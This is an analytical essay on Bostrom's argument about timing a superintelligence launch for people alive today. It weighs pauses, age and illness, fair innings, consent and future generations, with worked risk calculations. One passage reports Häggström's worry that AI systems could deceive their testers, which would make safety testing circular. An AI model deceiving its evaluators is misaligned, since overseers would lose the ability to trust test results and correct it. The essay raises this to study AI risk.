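### Who would do the pausing

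The leading company could pause on its own, taking extra precautions until a competitor caught up. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself, so it is unlikely to become permanent. If the evidence of danger were strong, the competitor might agree to pause too.

Bostrom says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. A lead that short could cover a pause for the 3.6 months in which he expects the fastest safety progress, but not for the 16 months that often come out best in his tables. The leader's pause might also slow its followers if they depend on copying its models, though probably not by enough to make up the difference.

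A government moratorium could last longer, but it could also outlast its purpose, especially if it grew out of a political movement that stigmatized superintelligence altogether. Bostrom thinks this is less likely if officials introduce the moratorium for practical reasons. In that case, he worries more about military exemptions and about leaders using AI to seize power at home. In theory, a law that allowed deployment once a system met safety standards would be better than a ban, but standards precise enough to work are difficult to write, as the weak tests in his own model show.

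A verifiable international prohibition that covered everyone would prevent developers from relocating and militaries from being exempt. It also carries the greatest risk of permanence, because development could not continue in any country. Getting such a prohibition would also be hard. A commenter on the EA Forum post *AI pause will likely backfire* doubted that the leaders of the United States, China, Russia and Israel would support a pause before seeing evidence of the danger, because they publicly describe AI as a technology they must have.

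Bostrom suggests a more limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced and both close to building dangerous systems, neither could safely stop alone. But both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centers were idle. This seems to fit his model best, since it could provide a late pause of about a year without requiring one project to be ahead. However, negotiators would have to prepare the inspections well in advance, because there would be no time to design them during a race.

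### From an ideal date to a policy

According to the theory of the second best in economics, a step toward an ideal can make things worse when the ideal itself is out of reach. Bostrom borrows the name for his discussion of policy. A perfectly timed pause might be good for existing people even though every available way of getting one is bad. Similarly, every available way of speeding up AI might weaken safety, even if a swift arrival is good in the model.

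The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that readers will keep this distinction in mind. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies his calculations seem to support. He writes that the prospect of policymakers getting hold of Bostrom's paper gives him nightmares. Another critic predicted that people would quote the paper as vague support for acceleration, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. Such quotation is more plausible because the paper's slogan begins with "swift".

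Most real decisions involve much smaller changes in the pace of AI development. Bostrom's examples are restrictions on chip exports, taxes on data centers, and employment laws that make it harder to lay off workers. Governments adopt or reject such measures mainly for other reasons, but each would probably slow AI a little, and it is useful to know whether the slowdown counts for or against them.

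Suppose a data-center tax delays every developer by a month while safety research continues. If the risk falls by 5 percent a year, the delay saves more existing people than die because of it, provided the launch would otherwise carry a catastrophe risk above about 13 percent. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the threshold is about 43 percent. Both figures assume that launching a month earlier would save everyone who dies during that month, so the true thresholds are probably lower.

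It also matters whom a policy slows. Export controls that hold back only the leader's rivals would lengthen the leader's advantage, allowing a longer pause after the capability arrives, but they could also convince those rivals that they are in a race. A tax in the leading country alone would shorten the lead, so the world might reach the capability slightly later but with less time to make it safe. Slowing chip progress everywhere would avoid an overhang, and McAleese notes that it would keep the possible builders few and visible. He also thinks it would be difficult, because chipmakers have strong reasons to keep improving their products.

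## Should older and sicker people accept more risk than younger people?

The launch dates in Bostrom's basic model suit a person with forty years left to live. Someone with much less time has reason to want superintelligence sooner, even at greater risk, while someone with more time has reason to wait for a safer launch.

In one example, a man has nine expected years left and a woman has sixty. A successful launch would give each of them 1,400 years. The probability of catastrophe starts at 50 percent, and safety work cuts it by a tenth of its current value each year. Under the earlier stopping rule, the man should want a launch once the risk is below 51 percent, so he should want one today. The woman should wait until the risk falls to 13 percent, which takes nearly 13 years.

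The first year of safety work lowers the risk from 50 to 45 percent, which gains each of them about 70 expected years. But he has an 11 percent chance of dying during that year and missing a launch worth 700 expected years, so he loses about 78 expected years by waiting. She has a 1.7 percent chance of dying, so she loses about 12.

They disagree much less about whether to launch at all. Compared with never launching, an immediate launch raises his life expectancy at any risk below 99 percent, and hers at any risk below 96 percent. Their limits differ widely only if the medical gains are modest. If superintelligence added just twenty years to each life, his limit would be 69 percent and hers 25 percent.

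This example unrealistically assumes that each person's risk of death stays the same every year. In the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, based on American deaths in 2023, a man of 79 can expect to live another 9.0 years, but his chance of dying within a year is 5 percent. A woman of 22 can expect another 59.8 years and has a 0.05 percent chance of dying within a year. Most of their risk comes later, so both can wait longer than the simple model implies. With the table's death rates in the stopping rule, the man should wait 2.7 years and launch at a risk of 38 percent. The woman should wait about 29 years, until the risk is just over 2 percent. Assuming a constant death rate therefore makes his launch date too early and understates the conflict between them, since their best dates are 26 years apart instead of 13.

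### Illness and poverty

A fatal illness raises the acceptable risk, as old age does. If the 22-year-old had a cancer that left her an average of two years to live, she would accept a launch at a risk of up to 82 percent under the rule.

Illness can also make life worse without shortening it. Suppose two people each have forty years left and discount later years at 3 percent. Chronic pain gives one of them a quality weight of 0.3, the other has a weight of 0.9, and a successful launch would raise both to 1. The person in pain should stop waiting when the risk reaches 29 percent, after 5.3 years, and the healthier person at 17 percent, after 10.2 years. (Without discounting, their dates would be almost the same, because a few bad years hardly count next to 1,400 good ones.)

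Poverty tends to make people's lives both harder and shorter. Bostrom argues that people whose lives are hard have less to lose in a catastrophe and more to gain from abundance. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) estimates that Asian Americans aged 20 have another 66.3 years to live on average, compared with 52.5 for American Indians and Alaska Natives, who have much higher poverty rates. In the constant-hazard model, that difference makes the best launch date about two years earlier for the group with fewer years left.

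Between countries, the effect on lifespan probably goes the other way, because people in poor countries are younger on average and so have more years left. Bostrom considers this possibility and replies that their youth narrows the gap in remaining life expectancy but does not close it, which looks wrong. His own figure of forty years is life expectancy at birth minus the median age. The same calculation gives about 45 years for Africa, where the median age is about 19, and 37 for Europe, where it is about 43. Going by mortality alone, the average African has reason to wait longer than the average European. Hunger and bad housing are still reasons to hurry, provided the gains would reach the people who suffer from them.

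### One date for everybody

A launch happens once, so society has to pick one date, which will be wrong for many people. The next table applies the American death rates to the 79-year-old man and the 22-year-old woman and shows how the best date changes with the weight given to each person.

| Whose years count | Best wait | Risk at launch | His expected years | Her expected years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
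| Only his | 2.7 years | 38% | 750 | 870 |
| Both, his double | 4.5 years | 31% | 730 | 970 |
| Both equally | 6.2 years | 26% | 680 | 1,040 |
| Both, hers double | 9 years | 19% | 550 | 1,130 |
| Only hers | 29 years | 2% | 9 | 1,340 |

The older man would almost certainly be dead by the launch date that is best for the younger woman, whereas launching on his best date would still give her about two thirds of the years she could have had. Because her date is far worse for him than his is for her, a planner who counts them equally chooses a date much closer to his.

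But the world has far more people like her than like him. When everyone alive counts equally, the best wait depends on how many people die each year. The earlier figure of about 17 years, for a risk that starts at 50 percent, was based on those deaths.

Bostrom thinks the date should be earlier than equal counting implies, because of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. He gives the example of a hundred-dollar bill that could go to a poor person or a rich one. The poor person would probably benefit more. But even if the rich person would benefit just as much, perhaps because he is out of cash and needs a taxi, a prioritarian would still give it to the poor person, who has the stronger claim. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor likewise have stronger claims than people who are comfortable and secure, and that their interests favor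 an early launch, partly because many of them can't wait for a safer one.

How much earlier the launch comes depends on the size of the extra weight, which Bostrom does not specify. In the table, doubling the weight given to the man brings the launch forward by less than two years.

### Is an old person worse off than a young one?

The prioritarian argument favors the elderly only if being old makes a person worse off. An 80-year-old will probably die soon, but she has already had a long life, which a child may never get. Bostrom compares four ways of deciding who counts as worse off.

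| What makes someone better off | Who is worse off | Effect on the launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years remaining | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Later |
| More years in total | People who will die young | Depends on medical progress |
| Reaching about seventy (a "full cup") | People who may die before seventy | Later |

Bostrom rejects basing priority on how many years people have already lived. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let the recipient live to 50. The 10-year-old has had less life, but it seems odd to say that this gives him the better claim, since both will die at the same age without the drug. Counting total years of life treats them equally, which Bostrom finds more plausible.

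He then argues that counting total years of life also favors an early launch in rich countries. If life expectancy keeps rising as it has recently, he expects people around 80 to have the shortest total lives, because young people can expect decades of medical progress.

At current death rates, old Americans can expect longer total lives than young Americans. At the rates that Arias and colleagues report for 2024, a 20-year-old can expect to live to 79.7, a 50-year-old to 82.0 and an 80-year-old to 89.4. Medical progress would have to add nearly ten years to the 20-year-old's expected lifespan to match the 80-year-old's. That could happen over six decades, but American life expectancy at birth rose only from 78.7 in 2010 to 79.0 in 2024. Unless progress speeds up, a prioritarian who counts total years should give the young extra weight, which favors a later launch.

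Bostrom's conclusion is better supported if a breakthrough in life extension is coming even without superintelligence. In that case, people who will die just before it arrives, most of whom are old today, are much worse off than those who will live to see it. But the breakthrough would also give the young another way to reach a very long life, so they would have less reason to risk launching superintelligence early.

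### Fair innings

Bioethicists have debated a similar question about scarce medical care for decades. The philosopher John Harris set out the "fair innings" argument, named after a batter's turn in cricket, in his 1985 book *The Value of Life*, and the health economist Alan Williams defended a version of it in 1997. On this view, everyone is entitled to a normal span of life, perhaps seventy years. A death at 85 may be very sad, but it is not unfair in the way a death at 25 is, so when doctors can't save everyone, they should first save people who have not yet had a normal span.

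The view does not have to treat old people as less valuable. Everyone who reaches old age was young first, so a rule that protects the young protects each person when most of their share of life is still to come. The view gives other people's first seventy years priority over anyone's years after seventy, but it doesn't imply that those later years are worthless.

The risk to young people is a serious objection to an early launch. On the 79-year-old's preferred date, the 22-year-old faces a 38 percent chance of dying at 24, and a small child faces the same chance of dying before starting school. If the launch is delayed, most of the people who die in the meantime will already have had a normal lifespan. A prioritarian who looks at how lives actually turn out should be especially worried about the child, because few people are worse off than someone who dies at five. Bostrom instead ranks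 people by how their lives would go without superintelligence, which leaves out the possibility that the launch itself could make the child one of the worst off.

Bostrom considers a more extreme "full cup" view, on which living far beyond seventy does a person little good. This is a claim about value, whereas fair innings concerns what people owe each other. If years after seventy counted for nothing, the 79-year-old would have nothing to gain or lose from the launch. The 22-year-old can already expect about 46 of the 48 years before her seventieth birthday, and superintelligence could add little more than one. If the alternative were never launching, she should therefore refuse any immediate launch with a risk above about 3 percent, unless it would also make those years much better. If it made them twice as good, her limit would be about 51 percent.

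Bostrom replies that people confuse age with the frailty that now comes with it. Extra years of pain, loneliness and dependence may not be worth much, but superintelligence is supposed to restore youthful health to old people and their friends. He asks why life should then stop being valuable just because someone has lived seventy years.

This is a good answer to the full-cup view, but it is less effective against the fair-innings view. Defenders of fair innings can grant that a rejuvenated 80-year-old has a great deal to gain and still ask why a child should risk nearly everything for it. Another of Bostrom's observations could help him. If people normally lived to 500, he notes, a fair innings would presumably be 500 years, so a successful launch might make everyone who died at 80 during the wait look cheated. But defenders could reply that nobody is cheated of a lifespan that did not exist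 when they died, and that a failed launch would not raise the normal lifespan.

### What very old patients say about their lives

Bostrom also cites evidence that people over 80 value living longer even when they are ill. In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) interviewed 414 patients at four American academic medical centers. They asked how much of a year in their current health patients would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health, a method called time trade-off.

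On average, the patients thought 9.7 months in excellent health was as good as a year in their current state. More than two thirds would give up at most one month of that year for excellent health, although fewer than a third rated their current quality of life as excellent or very good. Their answers varied widely, and 6 percent would accept two weeks or less of excellent health in place of the year.

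The researchers also asked the patients' surrogates, who would make decisions if the patients became unable to, how much time the patients would give up. The surrogates' estimates were generally too high, and one in five was off by at least three months. A year later, the surviving patients were slightly less willing to trade time away. In the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, Tsevat suggested that people are reluctant because they get used to illnesses they once thought they could not bear.

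The study is evidence against the idea that most very old people have had enough of life. But it included only patients who could be interviewed and understood the question, so it probably missed many of the frailest, including those with severe dementia.

The study by Tsevat and colleagues also weakens Bostrom's argument that people with a poor quality of life can rationally accept more risk because they have less to lose. On average, the patients gave their current health a weight of 0.81, so by their own judgment excellent health would make each year only about 1.2 times as good. Their reason to hurry is mostly that they will die soon. And someone who would not trade twelve months in their current health for ten months in excellent health may not want to risk all twelve on an AI launch, although the researchers asked about trades with guaranteed outcomes, not gambles.

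### Grandparents and grandchildren

These calculations assume that each person cares only about their own years of life. Most grandparents don't think this way, and Bostrom accepts that an old person might prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake. But young people might also want an earlier launch for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He concludes that concern for relatives "might total up to roughly a wash".

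Suppose the man of 79 is the woman's grandfather. If he values her years half as much as his own, his best date is 4.5 years from now, the date in the table that counts his years double. If she values his years half as much as hers, her best date is nine years from now. Their love for each other therefore doesn't cancel out, because it narrows the gap between their best dates to less than five years, from 26 when each counted only their own years.

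Bostrom is right about the social total if love is equally strong in both directions, because love then adds the same weight to old and young. But it may not be, since many parents would die to save a child and few would want the child to die for them. If the grandfather values his granddaughter's years twice as much as his own, while she values his half as much as hers, their combined preferences give her years double weight, and the best date for the two of them moves from 6.2 years to nine.

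Adding prioritarian weights has a similar but smaller effect. Bostrom points out that if the interests of the old count extra, so do those of the people they love, who are mostly younger. He calls this shift toward a later launch "quite subtle".

Love also affects how people see the two kinds of danger. During a wait, families lose members one at a time, usually the oldest first, while a catastrophe kills the whole family at once. In the models, these losses are equal if the expected number of lost years is the same, but a grandmother who could accept her own death as long as her grandchildren survived would not see them as equal. One commenter on Bostrom's post asked what parent would take years of life from their children. A parent whose child is dying of leukemia might answer differently, since the launch may be the child's best chance.

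Häggström, who is 58, criticizes this part of the paper for counting only love between people alive today, which leaves out his concern for future generations. His objection would apply even if affection among the living canceled out perfectly.

### Is the argument only for the old and sick?

Another commenter thought that what Bostrom called a person-affecting view was the outlook of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family". A defender of the paper replied that Bostrom openly says the old and sick have the most to gain from an early launch, and that his main models include other considerations that lengthen the wait.

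The charge is unfair if taken literally. The basic model assumes that a typical person has forty years left to live, and young people also gain from superintelligence if the risk can be made low enough. The model also takes some account of families, because it averages over everyone alive, including people's children.

But the charge is partly true because the model assumes a constant 2.5 percent yearly risk of death. In the Social Security Administration table, a man faces that risk at about 71, when he has only 14 years left. An American man with forty years left is about 38, and his yearly risk is 0.3 percent. With a 50 percent starting risk, the model's recommended wait for him is 9.4 years, but it would be about 19 years using his actual death rates.

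## Who bears the risk of catastrophe, and must they agree to it?

A catastrophe would kill the same people whom superintelligence might save. Someone who counts only people alive today therefore has a strong reason to reduce the risk, and several researchers have estimated how much reducing it would be worth to those people.

### What precaution is worth to people alive today

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis (2018) calculated that if all 7.6 billion people then alive died at once, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed a 1 percent chance of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and a program that removes a hundredth of that risk for $1 billion a year. Allowing for uncertainty in these numbers, he estimated that the program would save a year of life for between $1,500 and $26,000, with a mean of $9,200.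 This is worse value than the best global health programs but better than much health spending in rich countries.

A risk of 1 percent a century is far lower than most estimates for AI. If the risk were 1 percent a year and a billion dollars still removed a hundredth of it, saving a year of life would cost about $90. Lewis also counted only ordinary lifespans. Anyone who expects survivors to live for 1,400 years should value their survival more than forty times as highly, so the expectation of very long lives, which makes superintelligence so attractive, also makes safety more valuable.

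Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies use for road safety and pollution. They combine published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and conclude that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They propose precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and lower the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, and with a steep discount because the benefit comes later, the precautions are worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive, which is more than the precautions would cost.

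The 0.1-point figure is a judgment, and Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is closer to the truth. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemize, at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance.

After modeling how much extinction risk AI's benefits could justify, Charles Jones asked how much people should spend to reduce that risk. In his model, from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), a single catastrophe may occur at the end of a ten-year period. Until then, people divide their income between consumption and safety, and they care only about their own lives. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 percent. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The average American's remaining life is valued at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption.

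On these assumptions, Jones finds that the best amount to spend on safety is 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Across ten million simulations with other values, the best amount averages 8.1 percent. In a third of them it is zero, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

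However, the baseline result in this March 2025 version fails a simple check. Average consumption is $56,000 a year, so spending 15.8 percent for ten years costs each person about $88,000. Lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 to someone whose life is valued at $10 million. The formula seems to measure spending in ten-year blocks of income but the value of life in single years, which makes spending on safety look ten times as worthwhile as it is. With consistent units, the best share to spend is 15.8 percent if the starting risk is 10 percent, about 8 percent if it is 5 percent, and zero if it is below about 2.4 percent. The simulations use the same formula, so their averages are also too high.

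Heavy spending on safety therefore still makes sense for people who accept the AI researchers' median estimate of 5 percent, but not for those who think the risk is 1 percent. This conclusion depends on Jones's guess about what the money would achieve. If the first few billion dollars could fix some obvious problems cheaply, that money would be worth spending even if the risk were much lower.

These estimates do not settle whether to delay a launch. Spending money on safety research does not shorten anyone's life, so a person who wants superintelligence soon can support it without giving up anything she cares about. But delaying a launch does lead to deaths. Shulman and Thornley list missed cures among the burdens of very cautious regulation, and doubt that voters would tolerate heavy burdens of that kind for the sake of future generations.

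### Asking the passengers

Government agencies estimate the value of a life partly from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs. Workers can refuse these jobs, but nobody can opt out of an AI launch that might kill everyone. Unlike Bostrom's heart patient, a developer would be choosing for everyone else too, including children too young to understand the choice.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses a taxi ride to illustrate the problem. A passenger is traveling with his two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5,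 but remarks that the driver, unlike Altman, asked first.

The example makes the benefit look trivial, but supporters of faster AI hope for centuries of extra life. The example would be closer if the passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal. Jumping might then be a good bet for him, but the driver should still ask, and the healthy relatives might prefer to wait for the bridge to come down.

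The passengers also know the odds, whereas nobody has reliable odds for AI. A surgeon can tell a patient how many people died in earlier operations of the same kind. AI companies test their systems before release, but Häggström considers this testing largely circular, because the results are trustworthy only if the system is not deceiving its testers, and that is one of the things they need to find out.

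Häggström does not think every risk requires permission. Crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global disaster, but people do it without asking everyone else's permission. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development, and gives 2 percent as his own. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

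Informed consent in medicine includes the right to refuse, and if eight billion people each had that right, a single objector could stop any large project. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that a weaker requirement should not be called informed consent, because individuals could not opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent rather than unanimous agreement, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his later reply to Bostrom, he calls consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" a reasonable minimum. He says Bostrom's silence on the subject suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset".

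A worldwide majority would have far more legitimacy than a few executives, but its approval wouldn't be like a patient's consent to surgery. People who voted against the launch would face the same danger as everyone else. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15 and could not vote. Parents can agree to a dangerous operation for a dying child, but such an operation is much harder to justify for a healthy child who could wait for a better surgeon.

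### Can good odds replace consent?

One commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that it ignores the patient's preferences and leaves the timing of the operation to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom disagreed, replying that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but someone can still analyze the tradeoffs to inform it. Similarly, one can study how different AI policies would affect people's interests without settling who should choose the policy. He added that the real outcome will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the more useful question may be how people should try to nudge it.

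Bostrom is right that these are separate questions. A cardiologist who calculates a patient's chances has not decided to operate. But this separation also limits what Bostrom's calculations can justify. A doctor may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if surgery would probably add decades to her life. Similarly, proof that a launch would raise everyone's life expectancy would not give a developer permission to go ahead. The paper's abstract partly blurs this distinction by describing high catastrophe probabilities as "often worth accepting" without saying who would accept them.

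Häggström also considers the defense that people are confused about what they want and would favor a launch if they thought clearly about their own well-being. He calls this paternalism. He does not oppose all paternalism, but he rejects offering people very long lives at a 95 percent risk of killing everyone.

Supporters of acceleration can argue that a moratorium requires consent too. A woman with terminal cancer has not agreed to one, and it may deprive her of the only treatment that could have saved her. If everyone could veto both a launch and a ban, no policy would be permissible. Häggström's proposal avoids this by requiring a majority for launching but not for waiting, which makes waiting the default.

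One reason to accept that default is that people who wait can change their minds, whereas nobody can reverse an extinction. This is a good reason to delay a decision by a year or two, but it is less convincing for a delay of decades, because many of the people who would want to change their minds would be dead.

### Does delay harm patients or only fail to help them?

Another reason for the default is that killing people seems worse than failing to save them. Barnett and a critic argued about this in the comments on Bostrom's paper. Barnett wrote that a pause would probably cause "grave harm" to billions of living people by holding back medical progress. The critic answered that a patient can sue a factory whose pollution gave her cancer, but cannot sue a scientist who retired a year before he would have discovered the cure, or an agency that denied him a grant.

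Barnett replied that a pause, unlike a retirement, blocks help by force. He compared a government that forbids companies to develop lifesaving AI to someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head, which would make the patient's death a harm. The critic agreed that the gunman harms the patient but did not think force was the reason. A surgeon who walks away halfway through an operation also harms the patient, the critic argued, whereas someone who forces a scientist to retire harms the scientist but not everyone whom the scientist's discoveries might have helped.

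The critic later conceded that dying is a harm to the person who dies, but he denied that regulators would be responsible for it, since the disease causes the death. He objected to the word "harm" because people expect a stronger justification for policies that hurt someone than for policies that fail to help. Barnett thought it mattered that patients die and that a different policy might have saved them, not whether they could sue.

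Barnett has the stronger argument about force. Blocking a rescuer is usually much worse than declining to attempt a rescue. But people may stop a rescue that endangers others. In 1967, the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but making it would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who could not be moved. She thought the hospital should not make the gas, even though the five would die without it. An official who forcibly stopped the staff from making it would be blocking a rescue, and would be right to do so.

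A launch differs from Foot's example because the fumes would certainly kill the sixth patient, whereas superintelligence might kill nobody. The sixth patient also gains nothing from the gas, whereas most people whom a launch endangers might also benefit from it. So whether a pause is justified depends on how large the danger is, and can't be decided just from the label "harm" or the use of force. Barnett acknowledged that his case for acceleration relies largely on the risk being low.

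### Two gambles with the same total

To make the size of the gamble easier to grasp, another commenter compared a 97 percent chance that everyone dies with a plan that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. The two are equivalent under Bostrom's launch-or-never comparison. The table assumes that the victims are chosen at random from 8.2 billion people.

| | 97% chance that everyone dies | Certain death for 97% of people |
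|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of a 1,400-year life | 3% | 3% |
| Expected years per person | 42 | 42 |
| Expected survivors | 246 million | 246 million |
| Chance that nobody survives | 97% | 0% |

A sum of expected life years ranks the two plans equally because it multiplies each person's years by her own probability of getting them and adds up the results. Whether people live or die together doesn't affect the total. Each person can expect 42 years under either plan, slightly more than the 40 she would have without superintelligence, so both plans rank above never launching in the simple model.

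The commenter thought nearly everyone would find the second plan horrible. He argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because it will probably leave nobody to have children. So if the second plan is unacceptable, the first is too. He also applied this reasoning to the timing models. With a starting risk of 50 percent and yearly safety progress of 10 percent, the best launch date still carries a risk of 18.6 percent, which corresponds to certain death for about 1.5 billion people.

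Bostrom replied with two reasons to treat the cases differently. A lottery that involves killing people may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are equally good or bad. The lottery would also give people equal chances but extremely unequal results, and some egalitarians care about results.

His first reason applies better to a government that declines to intervene than to a company that launches the system, because the company would be creating the risk of killing everyone rather than merely allowing it. Some developers might reply that a competitor would launch anyway. Häggström thinks this explains their behavior but doesn't excuse it, since the companies keep the race going by all reasoning this way.

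The second reason is correct. Both plans are fair before the outcome, since everyone has the same 3 percent chance. Afterward, the lottery leaves 246 million people with enormous lives and everyone else dead, while the all-or-nothing gamble treats everyone alike. But there is a 97 percent chance that the gamble leaves everyone dead, so the equality it produces is little reason to prefer it.

The commenter's argument is strongest at very high risks. People accept some policies that are almost certain to kill some people. Around 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, yet few people want to ban cars. The 97 percent lottery is so repellent partly because it kills nearly everyone for an average gain of two years. If it killed one person in a thousand and gave the rest 1,400 years, many people might be willing to enter it, though they would probably still object to being forced.

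### Complaints instead of totals

Contractualism offers a way to judge such risks without adding up life years. In T. M. Scanlon's version, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. People object only on their own behalf, so small benefits to a great many people cannot add up to outweigh one person's terrible loss. An act can pass this test even if nobody has actually agreed to it.

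Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. Those who take the "ex post" approach assess complaints by how things turn out, so a person who dies has the strongest possible complaint, however small the risk was. This approach seems to forbid both the lottery and any launch that ends in disaster. Taken strictly, it would also forbid air travel, because planes occasionally crash and kill people who never chose to fly. But it doesn't clearly favor waiting, since people who die during a delay would also have complaints.

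Contractualists who take the "ex ante" approach look at each person's prospects beforehand. The philosopher Johann Frick defended this view in 2015, arguing that it can be right to choose a vaccine that will certainly fail some children, provided nobody knows which ones and every child's prospects are better with it. On this view, the two 97 percent gambles are either both acceptable or both unacceptable, because each person's prospects are the same in both.

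A person could reasonably object to a launch that raises everyone's life expectancy if a different date would have been much better for her. If the launch came on the best date for the 79-year-old man in the earlier example, the 22-year-old woman would lose about 470 of the expected years she could have had. If it came on her best date, he would lose about 740. If it came after nine years, each would lose only about 200. A contractualist who wants to make the strongest complaint as weak as possible would therefore wait about nine years, nearly three years longer than someone who maximizes the pair's total expected years.

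## What if people alive today care about future generations?

So far, each person's stake in a launch has been the length and quality of their own life. But a sixty-year-old woman may also want her language to survive, or want people to still be playing the music she loves in two hundred years. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cut her life short and also keep these wishes from being fulfilled. Someone who counts only the interests of living people can still count the unfulfilled wishes as a loss, because they belong to a living person.

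The argument has two versions. The welfare version, which Bostrom models, adds up years of life weighted by their quality. The preference version measures how far each option gives living people what they want, including what they want for the world after they die. If people care a lot about humanity's survival, the preference version favors more caution.

One difficulty with the preference version is that getting what you want does not always make your life go better. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines meeting a sick stranger, hoping that she recovers and never hearing of her again. Her recovery would be good for her, but it seems odd to call it good for Parfit. A vague hope that humanity will continue may be like this. Humanity's survival is more closely tied to the wellbeing of someone who has spent decades on work meant to last, such as raising children or restoring a forest, because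 extinction would undo much of what she was trying to do with her life.

Counting preferences can also shrink the benefits of a launch. One commenter on Bostrom's paper observed that many religious and conservative people see the pursuit of immortality as hubris, and asked whether the analysis should use their preferences or those of transhumanists. If the alternative is never launching, a person with forty years left who puts no value on living longer should accept a risk of up to 50 percent for a launch that would make her life twice as good. She should accept a risk of only up to 17 percent if the launch would make her life 1.2 times as good.

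### The dispute over Bostrom's paper

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the paper combines a person-affecting stance with an "impoverished welfarist utilitarianism". He wrote that ordinary people want things that a count of quality-adjusted years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world that does not end, and a world they can understand.

Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He thought AI could help them understand the world by explaining it better, and pointed out that most people already use devices they don't understand. He said the desire for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimize existential risk, which he had set aside. That makes sense if extinction matters because of the people who would never be born. But Kulveit was describing what living people want, which is also relevant to an analysis of their own interests.

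Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and posts there as habryka, was harsher. He compared the paper's stance to that of someone who wants to avoid death and does not mind killing other people to do it. The comparison is unfair because the paper's model gives eight billion people equal weight. Another commenter replied that many people who devote their lives to helping others sincerely hold person-affecting views. Habryka's better point was that "considerations for existing people", a phrase from the paper's subtitle, should include existing people's concern for the future.

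Bostrom answered that governments usually work from an even narrower basis than his, putting little weight on people who might live thousands of years from now and not much on foreigners alive today. Habryka replied that governments consider the coming decades when they make climate rules and the coming centuries when they plan for nuclear waste. He thought they neglect the distant future mainly because they cannot predict it, and that extinction is an exception because everyone knows a country without people has no future. He was confident that nearly any politician would call it catastrophic if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until death.

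Bostrom countered that governments spend far more on amenities for current citizens than on addressing climate change or nuclear waste, and may even take more from future generations than they give, because they borrow to pay for present consumption. He claimed only that "benefit currently existing citizens" describes their behavior less badly than neutral concern for everyone who might ever live. He is probably right, but few people hold either view. Habryka had already granted that people care less about future generations than about themselves. People who care less can still want humanity to survive, and Bostrom's models give that wish no weight.

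### What birth rates and saving can show

Matthew Barnett defended the welfare version on different grounds, arguing that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, so the welfare and preference versions largely coincide. He accepted that people have some concern for humanity's future, but said it would have to be very strong to override their interest in avoiding Alzheimer's disease or keeping their parents alive. As evidence that this concern is weak, he again cited falling birth rates, as well as rising emissions after decades of climate debate, and research on how people discount the future.

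Birth rates show that many people won't take on the expense and work of another child to have more descendants, but they are weak evidence of whether those people want humanity to continue. With more than eight billion people alive, no couple needs to have a child to prevent extinction, and a woman who wants no children can still be horrified by the idea that nobody will ever have any. Many people also have fewer children than they say they want, because of housing costs, careers or the lack of a partner.

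Research on discounting mostly measures how people trade money now against money later. Someone may take $100 today over $120 next year because she has rent to pay or doubts that the money will come. Even if she discounted future lives too, extinction would still be a large loss. If there are 130 million births every year from now on and she discounts later births at 3 percent a year, together they count as much as 4.3 billion births today, or about half the number of people alive now. In the earlier choice between launching now and waiting ten years, waiting became better once future people counted for about four billion, so this discounted total is just enough to favor waiting.

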